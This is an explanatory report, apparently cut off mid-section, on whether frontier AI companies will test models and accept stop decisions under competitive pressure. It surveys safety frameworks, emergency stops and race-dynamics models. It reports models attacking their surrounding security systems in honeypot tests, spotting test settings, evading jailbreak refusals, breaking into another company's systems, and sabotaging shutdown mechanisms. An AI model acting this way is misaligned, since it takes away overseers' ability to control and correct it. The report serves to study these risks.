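# Whether AI companies will run safety tests and accept decisions to stop under competition and commercial pressure

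## What safety tests, stop decisions and emergency stops are

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before these companies sell access to a new model, they test whether it can do dangerous things, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. This testing is mostly voluntary. A safety framework is a company's own policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies pledged not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep within limits, but the pledge was not legally binding (Sloan, 2024, *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*).

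The tests required by such policies take time and computing power, and an unreleased model earns nothing while competitors catch up. So there is real doubt about whether companies will test properly and whether they will hold a model back when the results are bad.

### One model from training to sale

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a good example because its April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model) covers most of the steps.

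In pre-training, a model learns patterns from enormous amounts of data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they don't. Anthropic saved copies of Mythos Preview, which it calls snapshots, at various points during training. It tested several of them, as well as a version without safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as misuse filters and monitoring. A developer can therefore discover a danger during training and halt the run. It can keep the latest snapshot and continue from there later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a large run that the company paused and then restarted in August 2026.

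The next stage is internal deployment, a company's own use of a model before or without public release. Early signs of Mythos Preview's abilities worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use the model widely. Anthropic wanted to check that the model would not damage its systems. The model passed, and staff got access on 24 February. If it had failed, Anthropic could have withheld access or kept the model in a sealed environment for further study.

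AI models can cause harm before they are released to the public. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a safety test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, as concluding that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm". On this view, outside testers should start work during training, because a test just before release comes too late for some dangers.

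Before release, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer. They included government bodies, and they tested for risks from hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of human control. Anthropic then gave the model to a small number of partners for defensive security work and did not put it on general sale. Besides releasing or withholding a model, a company can delay it, restrict it to vetted customers or switch off particular functions.

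Once a model is released, the company's ability to stop it depends on where it runs. If customers use it through the company's servers, the company can cut off their access. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how Anthropic did this with two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026 after a US government order. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, the developer cannot recall the copies, so it can stop the model only before release.

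### What the tests look for

A safety evaluation can test whether a model is able to do something dangerous. Testers give the model tools and push it as hard as they can to find out what a determined attacker could get it to do. For example, OpenAI tested Astra, a model it was preparing in the summer of 2026, on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that material from the test might have leaked into the training data, so it built a new set of 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Human experts also had Astra attack a hardened web browser, and it built an attack that escaped the browser's protections.

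A model may be able to do something but never do it unasked, so developers also test its tendencies. OpenAI did this with "honeypots", which were very hard or impossible tasks in an environment where the model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, attacked those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence than misbehaviour, because the model may have recognised that it was being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become more likely to tell test settings from real use.

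When testing safeguards, testers assume that the model has a dangerous ability and check whether the protections around it work. They try "jailbreaks", which are ways of wording or splitting up a request so that the model complies when it should refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, so OpenAI adds separate filters and monitors accounts for patterns of abuse.

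The worst behaviour that testers find is a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explains. Current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability, so a clean result means only that the testers found nothing in the time they had. The same document cites a competition in which participants found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems.

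### From a test result to a decision

Safety frameworks usually link test results to decisions through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, a model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

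Suppose a company has promised not to release any model that can break into a typical water utility unaided until its misuse filter stops 99 out of 100 test attacks. The testers build twenty mock utilities. The previous model broke into none of them, but the new one breaks into nine, and the filter stops 93 out of 100 attacks. Read plainly, the promise requires the company to wait. But the head of product can argue that the mock utilities are easier to break into than real ones, so nine out of twenty doesn't put the model over the threshold. The engineers can ask for six weeks to improve the filter, and the chief executive can suggest selling to vetted customers in the meantime. Even with the test results, someone has to decide whether the company will wait.

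The burden of proof can greatly affect when a company stops work. OpenAI tightened security and paused some internal work on Astra in early August because it could not "rule out" the Critical level, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It did not announce that the model met the threshold until 1 September. Under a rule that required proof of danger first, the same work could have continued unchanged for more than three weeks.

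Thresholds also leave companies room for judgement, both in deciding whether a model has crossed one and in deciding whether to stop when it hasn't. Mythos Preview scored so high on many of Anthropic's objective tests that they gave the company little useful information, so it relied on trends and staff impressions, which it admits are subjective. With such subjective evidence, a company can persuade itself that a model has not crossed a threshold when it has. Anthropic also states that its framework did not require its decision against a general release.

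### Stop decisions and emergency stops

A stop decision is a decision to halt or delay a model's training, internal use or release, or to withdraw a released model, because of risk. The stop can last two weeks or be permanent. People normally reach the decision by discussing the test results over several days.

An emergency stop is an arrangement made in advance that lets a named person or body halt a model quickly when a defined danger appears, without having to win a debate first. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) sets out a fairly complete procedure. The project first defines "tripwire" abilities that trigger a halt. A member of technical staff who sees a reason to pause goes to one designated contact, who can carry out the pause without anyone else's agreement. More senior people must approve longer pauses. To resume, the technical team must present the board with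 a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that continuing would not pose intolerable risks.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar system that OpenAI runs internally. Detectors monitor a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these identify a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers, even if it never triggers a pause.

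This arrangement covers OpenAI's own research, and the company's staff make the decision. OpenAI plans to add the new safeguards to its safety framework. However, Perez, a law professor, compared the published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in October 2026 and found that none provided for halting a model already running.

Physically stopping a system can be as simple as cutting the power. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that developers who rent computers keep a direct line to the cloud operator, who can shut the machines down on request. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also describes shutdown as relatively straightforward while a system stays inside data centres. If the system has spread beyond them, someone has to find it before shutting it down.

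### Four separate questions

"Would AI companies stop?" bundles together four questions that can have different answers.

- **Does the company test well?** It may run every test in its framework and still give the testers too little time to find anything.
- **Does it act on a bad result?** The people who test are often not the people who decide. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination.
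- **Does it obey an outsider's order?** A company may trust its own judgement and reject a government's, or the reverse.
- **Can anyone carry out the stop?** With an open-weight model the developer may be entirely willing and still unable.

Evidence on one of these is a poor guide to the others. OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 are evidence that a company will act on its own findings, but not that it would obey someone else's. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is evidence that a company will obey a government order, but not that it would stop because of its own findings. Anthropic had put Fable 5 on public sale three days before the order and disputed the government's reasons, but it complied. It was unable to limit the withdrawal to foreign nationals, the only people the order covered, because it could not sort its users by nationality, so it had to cut off everyone.

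A stop may not be physically possible if AI agents (systems that carry out tasks through software tools with little supervision) work against it, as they might. Perez reviews experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs in order to finish a task. Those situations were contrived, and in a more realistic benchmark the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16%. A model also needs ordinary software to turn its output into actions, so an operator can revoke that software's passwords or cut its connection, whatever the model writes. This works as long as the operator controls every route the agent can use, which OpenAI did not when its test agents reached Hugging Face.

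Perez also examined 1,213 recorded incidents of harm from AI. In about 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Among the cases where a stop was possible but absent, 506 lacked the legal authority for one and 126 lacked the technology. Among autonomous systems, however, 30 of 35 lacked the technology. Most of those 30 were vehicles and robots, and only six were software agents, so this figure is weak evidence about frontier models.

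### The pressures on a company

Competition is the most familiar reason to doubt that a company will wait. If it spends six weeks fixing a filter, a competitor may release a comparable model and take its customers. The competitor can reason the same way, so both may hurry even if both would prefer to go slowly together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. This pressure is called race dynamics. More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies acknowledged it in a public letter in July 2026, which said that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories wanted the world to be able to slow the growth of capabilities across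 the industry so that safety work can keep up.

Even a company with no rivals would be under pressure to bring in income. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports from Anthropic's prospectus that the company took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but had committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* points out from the same filing that customers mostly pay by usage, while many of the costs are fixed. Delaying a model therefore delays the income from it, but the fixed costs still have to be paid.

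Companies sometimes sell the same ability that makes a model dangerous. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI regards sales of AI for cyber-defence as a critical source of revenue. Astra crossed the Critical threshold because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Companies also have commercial reasons for caution. Anthropic warned investors that failing to manage safety risks could hurt its brand and results, and it listed lawsuits as another risk, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. After the government-ordered withdrawal in June, Fortune (2026) raised the prospect of developers losing billions in revenue and foreign customers switching to suppliers in their own countries. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarises the view of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that safety helps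 sell models because businesses want ones they can easily control and understand.

It is unclear how far this offsets the other two pressures. Warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence, since companies going public routinely list everything that could go wrong. Amodei's argument is probably right about safety that customers notice in daily use, but a business buying a coding assistant has little way of knowing whether the model could also help with a biological weapon. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic told investors a serious accident at any developer could lead to a public backlash and new regulation for the whole industry. That gives each company a reason to want careful rivals, but it also means that a company's own care only partly protects it.

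The biggest gap is between what an accident costs the company and what it costs other people. Suppose delaying a release by a month loses a company $1 billion in sales and lowers the chance of an accident from 3% to 1%. If the accident would cost the company $20 billion, the delay saves it $400 million on average, less than the $1 billion in lost sales. If the accident would also cost outsiders $200 billion, the delay avoids $4.4 billion of expected losses in total, but a company that counts only its own losses will still release the model without waiting.

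## Theory: when competing developers race and when they hold back

Game theorists study race dynamics by specifying what each player can do and how much each player values each outcome. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by switching alone. The conclusions follow mathematically from the assumptions, but nobody has measured most of the quantities involved. The models can therefore help us work out which conditions make restraint stable, but are close to useless for estimating how likely a disaster is.

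### Cutting safety to finish first

Much of the later work on AI races builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford paper that models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins and switches on its AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

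A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with caution. When µ is small, a team can overtake almost anyone by dropping its precautions.

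Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, where e is the level of enmity between teams. But with n teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. These effects balance when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is 1 or more, teams choose full safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which grows with the number of teams and their enmity.

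If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take more risk than strong ones. If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the leader's margin over the second team, Δ, matters. The leader's safety is then Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1, because the leader cuts its precautions until the runner-up no longer gains by undercutting it. With e = 1 and a margin of 0.3, the leader launches an AI that has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

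The formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk in this model, but not always. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal (µ = 4, e = 0.5), the risk is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two. It is lower with five because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

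Surprisingly, knowing how close rivals are makes the race in the model more dangerous, because a team with a rival close behind knows that a small cut in safety can decide the outcome. I wouldn't apply this result to AI companies without checking the model's assumption that each team chooses only once and can never respond to what the others do.

The model also doesn't include an option to wait, since somebody always switches on an AI. It is therefore relevant to how carefully companies test, but of little use for judging whether they would stop.

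Companies could change enmity by agreement more easily than anything else in the model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every firm to give away a share τ of any enormous profits. The losers then have less to lose, which has the same effect as lowering e. If firms pledge half of the winnings to causes they value almost as much as their own profits, effective enmity falls by a little under half. In the model, firms gain most from signing when the race is most dangerous. The pledge takes effect only once every competitor has signed, and the winner might be powerful enough to ignore it.

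### Safe and unsafe work over many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) splits the race into W rounds, and each developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE in every round. SAFE has a cost c and moves the developer at speed 1, while UNSAFE has no cost and moves it at a higher speed s. Developers share a benefit b in each round according to their speed. The first to finish takes a large prize B, and developers who tie split it.

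A developer that always works UNSAFE loses everything with probability p, and one that does so half the time runs half that risk. In each round, someone may also discover the unsafe work, and the developer then earns nothing for that round.

These developers belong to a population and copy whichever strategy has been doing well in it, rather than calculating an equilibrium. Some always play SAFE, some always play UNSAFE, and others start with SAFE and then repeat their opponent's previous move.

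When the finish is near, the prize matters far more than the income from each round. Two UNSAFE developers split the same prize as two SAFE ones, but they get it s times sooner and keep it with probability 1 − p. Both therefore do better if they both play SAFE when s(1 − p) is less than 1, that is, when p is above 1 − 1/s.

Safe behaviour spreads only when p is above a higher cutoff, 1 − 1/(3s). This cutoff comes from adding up what each type of developer gets against both types of opponent. A SAFE developer gets half the prize against another SAFE one and nothing against an UNSAFE one. An UNSAFE developer gets the whole prize against a SAFE opponent and half against another UNSAFE one, in both cases faster but only with probability 1 − p. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the first cutoff is 33% and this one is 78%.

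Between 33% and 78%, developers would all be better off working safely but end up working unsafely, so regulation helps. Above 78%, they work safely anyway, so a rule changes little. Below 33%, Han and colleagues conclude that requiring precautions does harm because it lowers the developers' average payoff.

I think the last conclusion is much weaker than it looks, because "social welfare" in the model means the developers' own payoffs. At a disaster risk of 30%, two UNSAFE developers have an expected payoff 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times that of two SAFE ones. That 5% gain is a poor reason to accept a 30% chance of disaster if the disaster also hurts people outside the race.

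When the finish is far away, income from each round matters more than the prize, and whether developers work safely depends mostly on the chance that unsafe work is discovered. With b = 4, c = 1 and a 50% chance of discovery per round, safe behaviour spreads at any level of disaster risk. Yet developers would earn more by working unsafely whenever that risk is below a third. Han and colleagues say that policy should then encourage risk-taking, but this again considers only the benefit to developers. AI companies today seem to be between the two cases, as they earn a lot from each model while chasing a much bigger prize.

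Developers that copy their opponents make little difference when the finish is near. By the time such a developer switches to UNSAFE, it is one round behind and, in this model, loses the entire prize, so its retaliation comes too late to deter anyone. What players expect of each other matters more in a laboratory version of the game, analysed in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). If players must choose always-safe or always-unsafe, both are stable when the maximum risk is between about 52% and 92%.

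Whether developers play safe also depends on who competes with whom. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, ran the game on networks in which a few developers have many connections and most have few. Unsafe play was much rarer than when all developers were equally connected, presumably because the others copy the well-connected ones. This probably matters less for the frontier companies, which are few and all watch each other, than for the wider industry.

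### Choosing how fast to go

Neither of these models lets a company pause and later start again. A more recent model, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), does. The paper cites Amodei's September 2026 call for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In the model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability grows at its chosen speed, while a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparedness, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1.

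The danger depends on D, how far the more capable firm is above the safety threshold. There is no danger unless D is positive. When it is, disaster occurs at a yearly rate, called the hazard, of λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D), where φ starts at zero and never falls as D grows. A constant hazard of 0.10 means about a 9.5% chance of disaster in a year. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing models stay above the threshold until safety catches up.

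A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability A′ earns exp(αA − βA′) a year. Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate r greater than α − β. The model assumes that development is free and that a firm that pauses keeps earning from its existing AI systems. This isolates competition from the fixed costs that make delay expensive for real companies.

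Suppose that the two firms are level with each other and exactly at the safety threshold, and that the hazard above the threshold is constant at λ. Let α − β = 0.2, g = 0.5 and r = 0.3. If both firms pace, they advance at speed 0.5 and their profits grow by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 a year. With a discount rate of 0.3, that stream of profits is worth

1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5

times their current annual profit. If both race, their profits grow twice as fast, but a disaster may end them at any time. Racing is worth

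1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(0.1 + λ).

At λ = 0.05, racing is worth 6.7, so both firms prefer it. At λ = 0.15, it is worth 4, so both prefer to pace. Racing and pacing are worth the same when λ = (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.10 a year. That threshold is uncomfortably high, because at λ = 0.05 two racing firms have a 39% chance of being wiped out within ten years and still prefer to race.

### Whether either firm would break away

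The figures above compare the outcome when both firms pace with the outcome when both race. They don't by themselves show that neither firm would race if the other paced. In a prisoner's dilemma, for instance, both players also do better if they both cooperate, but cooperation still breaks down.

Pacing can't last when racing is worth more. A firm that races forever sets the frontier itself, so it faces the same hazard as in a joint race. Its rival can't be further ahead than in a joint race, so the firm earns at least 6.7 whatever the rival does, which is more than the 5 it would earn from pacing.

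When pacing together is worth more to firms than racing each other, they need a way to deter each other from speeding up. Suppose each firm paces for as long as the other has done so, and races forever if the other ever speeds up. If they see each other's progress immediately, a firm that speeds up gets no head start. It would get 4 from a joint race instead of 5 from pacing, so it keeps pacing.

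The threat works only if a firm would race once its rival did. If both firms slow from speed 1 to speed g, each loses (1 − g)(α − β) of profit growth. A firm that slows alone loses (1 − g)α, because its rival doesn't slow too. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, slowing alone loses 0.20 a year. As long as the hazard is at or below 0.20, racing is the best reply to a racing rival, so the threat is believable. Fudenberg and Koh prove that permanent pacing is then an equilibrium exactly when it pays at least as well as racing.

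The example therefore has three regions:

- **Below 0.10 a year**, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- **From 0.10 to 0.20**, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- **Above 0.20**, pacing is an equilibrium and racing no longer is, because a firm with a lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

When the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard". This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth as much as it is under the rising hazard.

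In the middle region, both firms would be better off if both paced, but a firm that expects its rival to race gains nothing by slowing down. This coordination problem is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, in which a firm would break its promise to pace unless someone enforced it. In the middle region, a firm wants to keep its promise as long as it believes the other will, so public commitments and ways of checking them could be enough.

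Faster safety research lets firms pace at a higher speed, so they give up less by pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cutoff falls from 0.10 to 0.04. At λ = 0.05, pacing is now worth 7.1 and racing still 6.7, so firms switch from preferring racing to preferring pacing. Patient firms are also more inclined to pace when the hazard rises with distance, because they give more weight to the dangerous later stages of a race. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance, racing remains a possible equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

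Firms can also start pacing too late. Suppose they are tied above the safety threshold with λ = 0.15. They could pause until safety catches up and then pace, but during the pause their profits don't grow and the hazard continues. With the numbers above, pausing beats racing only if safety needs less than about a year to catch up. If it needs longer, both firms prefer to keep racing, even though they would have preferred to pace if they had started at the threshold. Companies may therefore refuse a pause that they would have accepted earlier.

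### Hidden models and what rivals can see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees the other's progress as it happens. But rivals may not see a company's best models while the company is using them only internally. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag of L years between developing a capability and deploying it, and a firm's rival sees the capability only at deployment.

A firm that stops holding back can now race for L years before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival can retaliate by racing but can't close the gap, so the first firm earns higher profits until a disaster happens. The longer the lag, the stronger the incentive to race first.

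With α = 0.4, β = 0.2 and the other numbers as before, pacing is stable under their formula at λ = 0.15 only if the lag is shorter than about 3.1 years. At λ = 0.11, just above the lower cutoff, the limit falls to about six months. Pacing fails at any lag when λ is below the lower cutoff and works at any lag when λ is above the upper one. In the version with hidden models, joint racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag.

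Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest having an embedded evaluator track it, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. This is a good argument for letting outsiders see models long before release. Even if the outsiders find nothing dangerous, they help by assuring each company that its rivals aren't secretly speeding up. One gap in their theory is that it assumes AI models cause no harm until deployment, whereas OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

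I think this result differs from the earlier finding that knowledge makes races more dangerous mostly because players in the pacing game can respond to each other. In the game of Armstrong and colleagues, a team can use information only to decide how much to skimp on safety. In the pacing game, it can also use information to punish a rival that speeds up, and the prospect of punishment keeps the rival slow. AI companies constantly watch and respond to each other, so the pacing game describes them better in this respect.

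Still, transparency can backfire even when firms respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied firms that can stop only once, permanently, and whose danger ends when they do. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain date. In one example, using parameter values from their charts, that date is 3.5 units of time after the start, whereas a firm whose rival never started would stop after 1.9. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there can be equilibria in which both race until disaster, because a firm that stopped first would fall behind and stay exposed to the danger for too long before its rival noticed.

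In a further version of the model, each firm suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a great deal of trust, two rational firms almost never race forever. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible, and better monitoring can at first make things worse. A firm that will quickly find out whether its rival has stopped risks little by waiting for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Monitoring has to become faster still before stopping is stable again.

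Full publication would go much further than monitoring. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that developers slow to the jointly best pace if they all publish every capability finding immediately, because none of them can then get ahead. Real releases are delayed and incomplete, and they also help foreign rivals, which Gan's model doesn't include.

### A model in which danger deters nobody

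A model first circulated in December 2025 reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In Tan's (2026) *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two players each decide when to deploy an AI worth V. Deployment costs I and goes well with probability π. If it goes badly, both players lose D. The model assumes that the winner takes everything, so the first to deploy expects πV − (1 − π)D − I and the other expects −(1 − π)D.

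The disaster term is the same whether a player goes first or second, so it cancels when the player compares the two. The player will deploy as soon as V exceeds I/π, however large the disaster would be.

Suppose I is $10 billion, D is $1,000 billion and π is 80%. A player wants to go first once the AI is worth $12.5 billion, but the AI must be worth $262.5 billion for deployment to make money on average. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If D doubles, the lower value stays the same and the upper one rises to $512.5 billion, so a worse disaster makes the region wider.

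The calculation is correct, but it assumes that if one player doesn't deploy, the other will. If V is $100 billion, a player loses $130 billion on average by going first and $200 billion by going second, so going first is better, but if neither deploys, both lose nothing. Tan leaves out this third outcome on purpose, because the model describes a race already under way in which the rival's acceleration is a given. That is a fair description for a company convinced that its rivals will never stop, but the pacing model better fits companies that can see each other and respond, and in that model greater danger does favour restraint.

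Tan also expects monitoring to calm the early part of a race but to trigger a sprint at the end, when a player sees that its rival is about to win. Two changes would remove the suicide region. One is a deposit of at least 2D, which a player forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. Nobody could post that much against a global catastrophe, but Tan shows that a smaller deposit still raises the threshold for deployment. The other is to share the prize with the loser, who would have to receive about 49% of it in the example above.

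Whether players race also depends heavily on how much speed improves their chances. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models countries instead of companies, argues that self-interest can favour a moratorium when the outcome is uncertain, because racing then helps less. If two evenly matched players face a lot of uncertainty, racing against a rival that pauses raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to only 54%. With a tenth of the uncertainty, it rises to 82%.

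### Who suffers from a disaster

Most of these models assume that a disaster hits all developers equally. Developers would have more reason to wait if a disaster hurt only the company that caused it. In Tan's example, a player that could avoid the disaster by not deploying would wait until the AI was worth $262.5 billion, because its expected loss from a disaster would no longer be the same whether it deployed or waited. A company therefore has more reason to be careful about a lawsuit, which falls mainly on itself, than about an accident that sets off a backlash against the whole industry.

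Han and colleagues compared a version of their game in which developers share the disaster with one in which they don't. Sharing it didn't change the results for races with a near finish, but it made individual developers more willing to take risks when the finish was distant.

In all of the models, firms ignore the harm to everyone else. In the pacing model, a firm hit by a disaster loses only its future profits, which is why the firms in the example tolerate a hazard of up to 0.10 a year. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took social losses into account. An equilibrium in which firms race is therefore no evidence that the public finds racing acceptable, and even firms that pace may move faster than the public would accept.

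### More than two developers

The pacing model has only two firms, while at least half a dozen companies are competing at or near the frontier. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh explain that the result about the latest stopping date also holds with more than two firms, if every firm sees when another stops. Each firm that stops knows that the others will notice and follow, until the last one prefers to stop too. In Han's game, extra developers widen the range of conditions in which safety is better for everyone but doesn't spread, because a single UNSAFE developer can win the race.

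Gan quantifies this for a period in which AI progresses from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Developers choose what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. Finishing early improves their odds of a commercial prize, and each considers only the part of the danger it adds that falls on itself. Gan calibrates the model so that three racing developers devote 50% to capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. Two developers would devote 11% and face a 53% risk. Four or five would devote 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% risk. A common rule chosen to maximise the developers' joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the risk to 6%.

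One developer slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds all three. If one slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. This suggests that slowing down alone isn't pointless, but it also shows why companies ask for rules that bind their rivals.

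More safety work can also lead developers to speed up. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the racing developers raise their research share from 50% to 75%. The risk still falls, from 75% to 54%, but a common rule with the same safety share would lower it to 4%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, covers controls and audits but does not limit speed, so Gan doubts that it will slow the race.

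The exact figures are not very reliable, though the direction of the results seems more so. The 75% risk and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of competition to produce the 50% research share. If the risk from racing is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule still lowers it to about 4%, but that is a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the risk is below about 12%, developers don't race at the assumed speed, however strong the competition.

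### Disagreement about the danger

In the pacing model, both firms know the hazard and agree on where the safety threshold lies. Real companies do neither, because current tests can't rule out a dangerous ability and company leaders hold very different views of the risk.

Suppose one firm believes the hazard λ is 0.15 and the other believes it is 0.05. The worried firm values pacing at 5 and racing at 4. The other firm values racing at 6.7 and expects at least that much from racing, whatever its rival does. So it will race even if the worried firm is ready to pace. This reasoning, which goes a step beyond what Fudenberg and Koh prove, implies that the firms will all pace only if every one of them believes the hazard is above the cutoff, so the least worried firm effectively decides. Shared evidence about danger, such as test results that rivals accept, could therefore matter as much as evidence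 about who is ahead.

Companies may also agree that the danger is great but disagree about whose models are safer. Tan shows that this disagreement can be worse than complacency. If a player thinks that its own AI would go well with probability 80% and its rival's with probability 70%, going first seems to lower the chance of disaster from 30% to 20%. If the loss from a disaster, D, is $1,000 billion, that adds $100 billion to the value of deploying first, ten times the cost of deployment. The player would then rush to deploy even an AI with no commercial value. This motive grows stronger the more the player fears a disaster, so sincere concern about safety can make a company race harder if the company is confident enough in itself.

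Regulators face the same uncertainty. In Han's game, whether a rule is needed depends on where the risk falls relative to the 33% and 78% thresholds, and nobody can estimate the risk of frontier AI that precisely. But failing to make a needed rule is a worse mistake than making an unnecessary one, because it may allow a disaster that the developers themselves would have paid to avoid, whereas an unnecessary rule delays some profits.

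## Experiments: how people and language models play a simulated AI race

Game theory can show when players would gain by cutting corners on safety, but not whether real people would do it. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested this by paying volunteers to play a simplified race, and published the results in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Their game closely follows Han's earlier formal model, in which developers choose between SAFE and UNSAFE work in every round.

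### The rules

Domingos and Han recruited players on Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and paired them at random. Each player represented a company in what the instructions called a "technological race". The instructions didn't mention AI.

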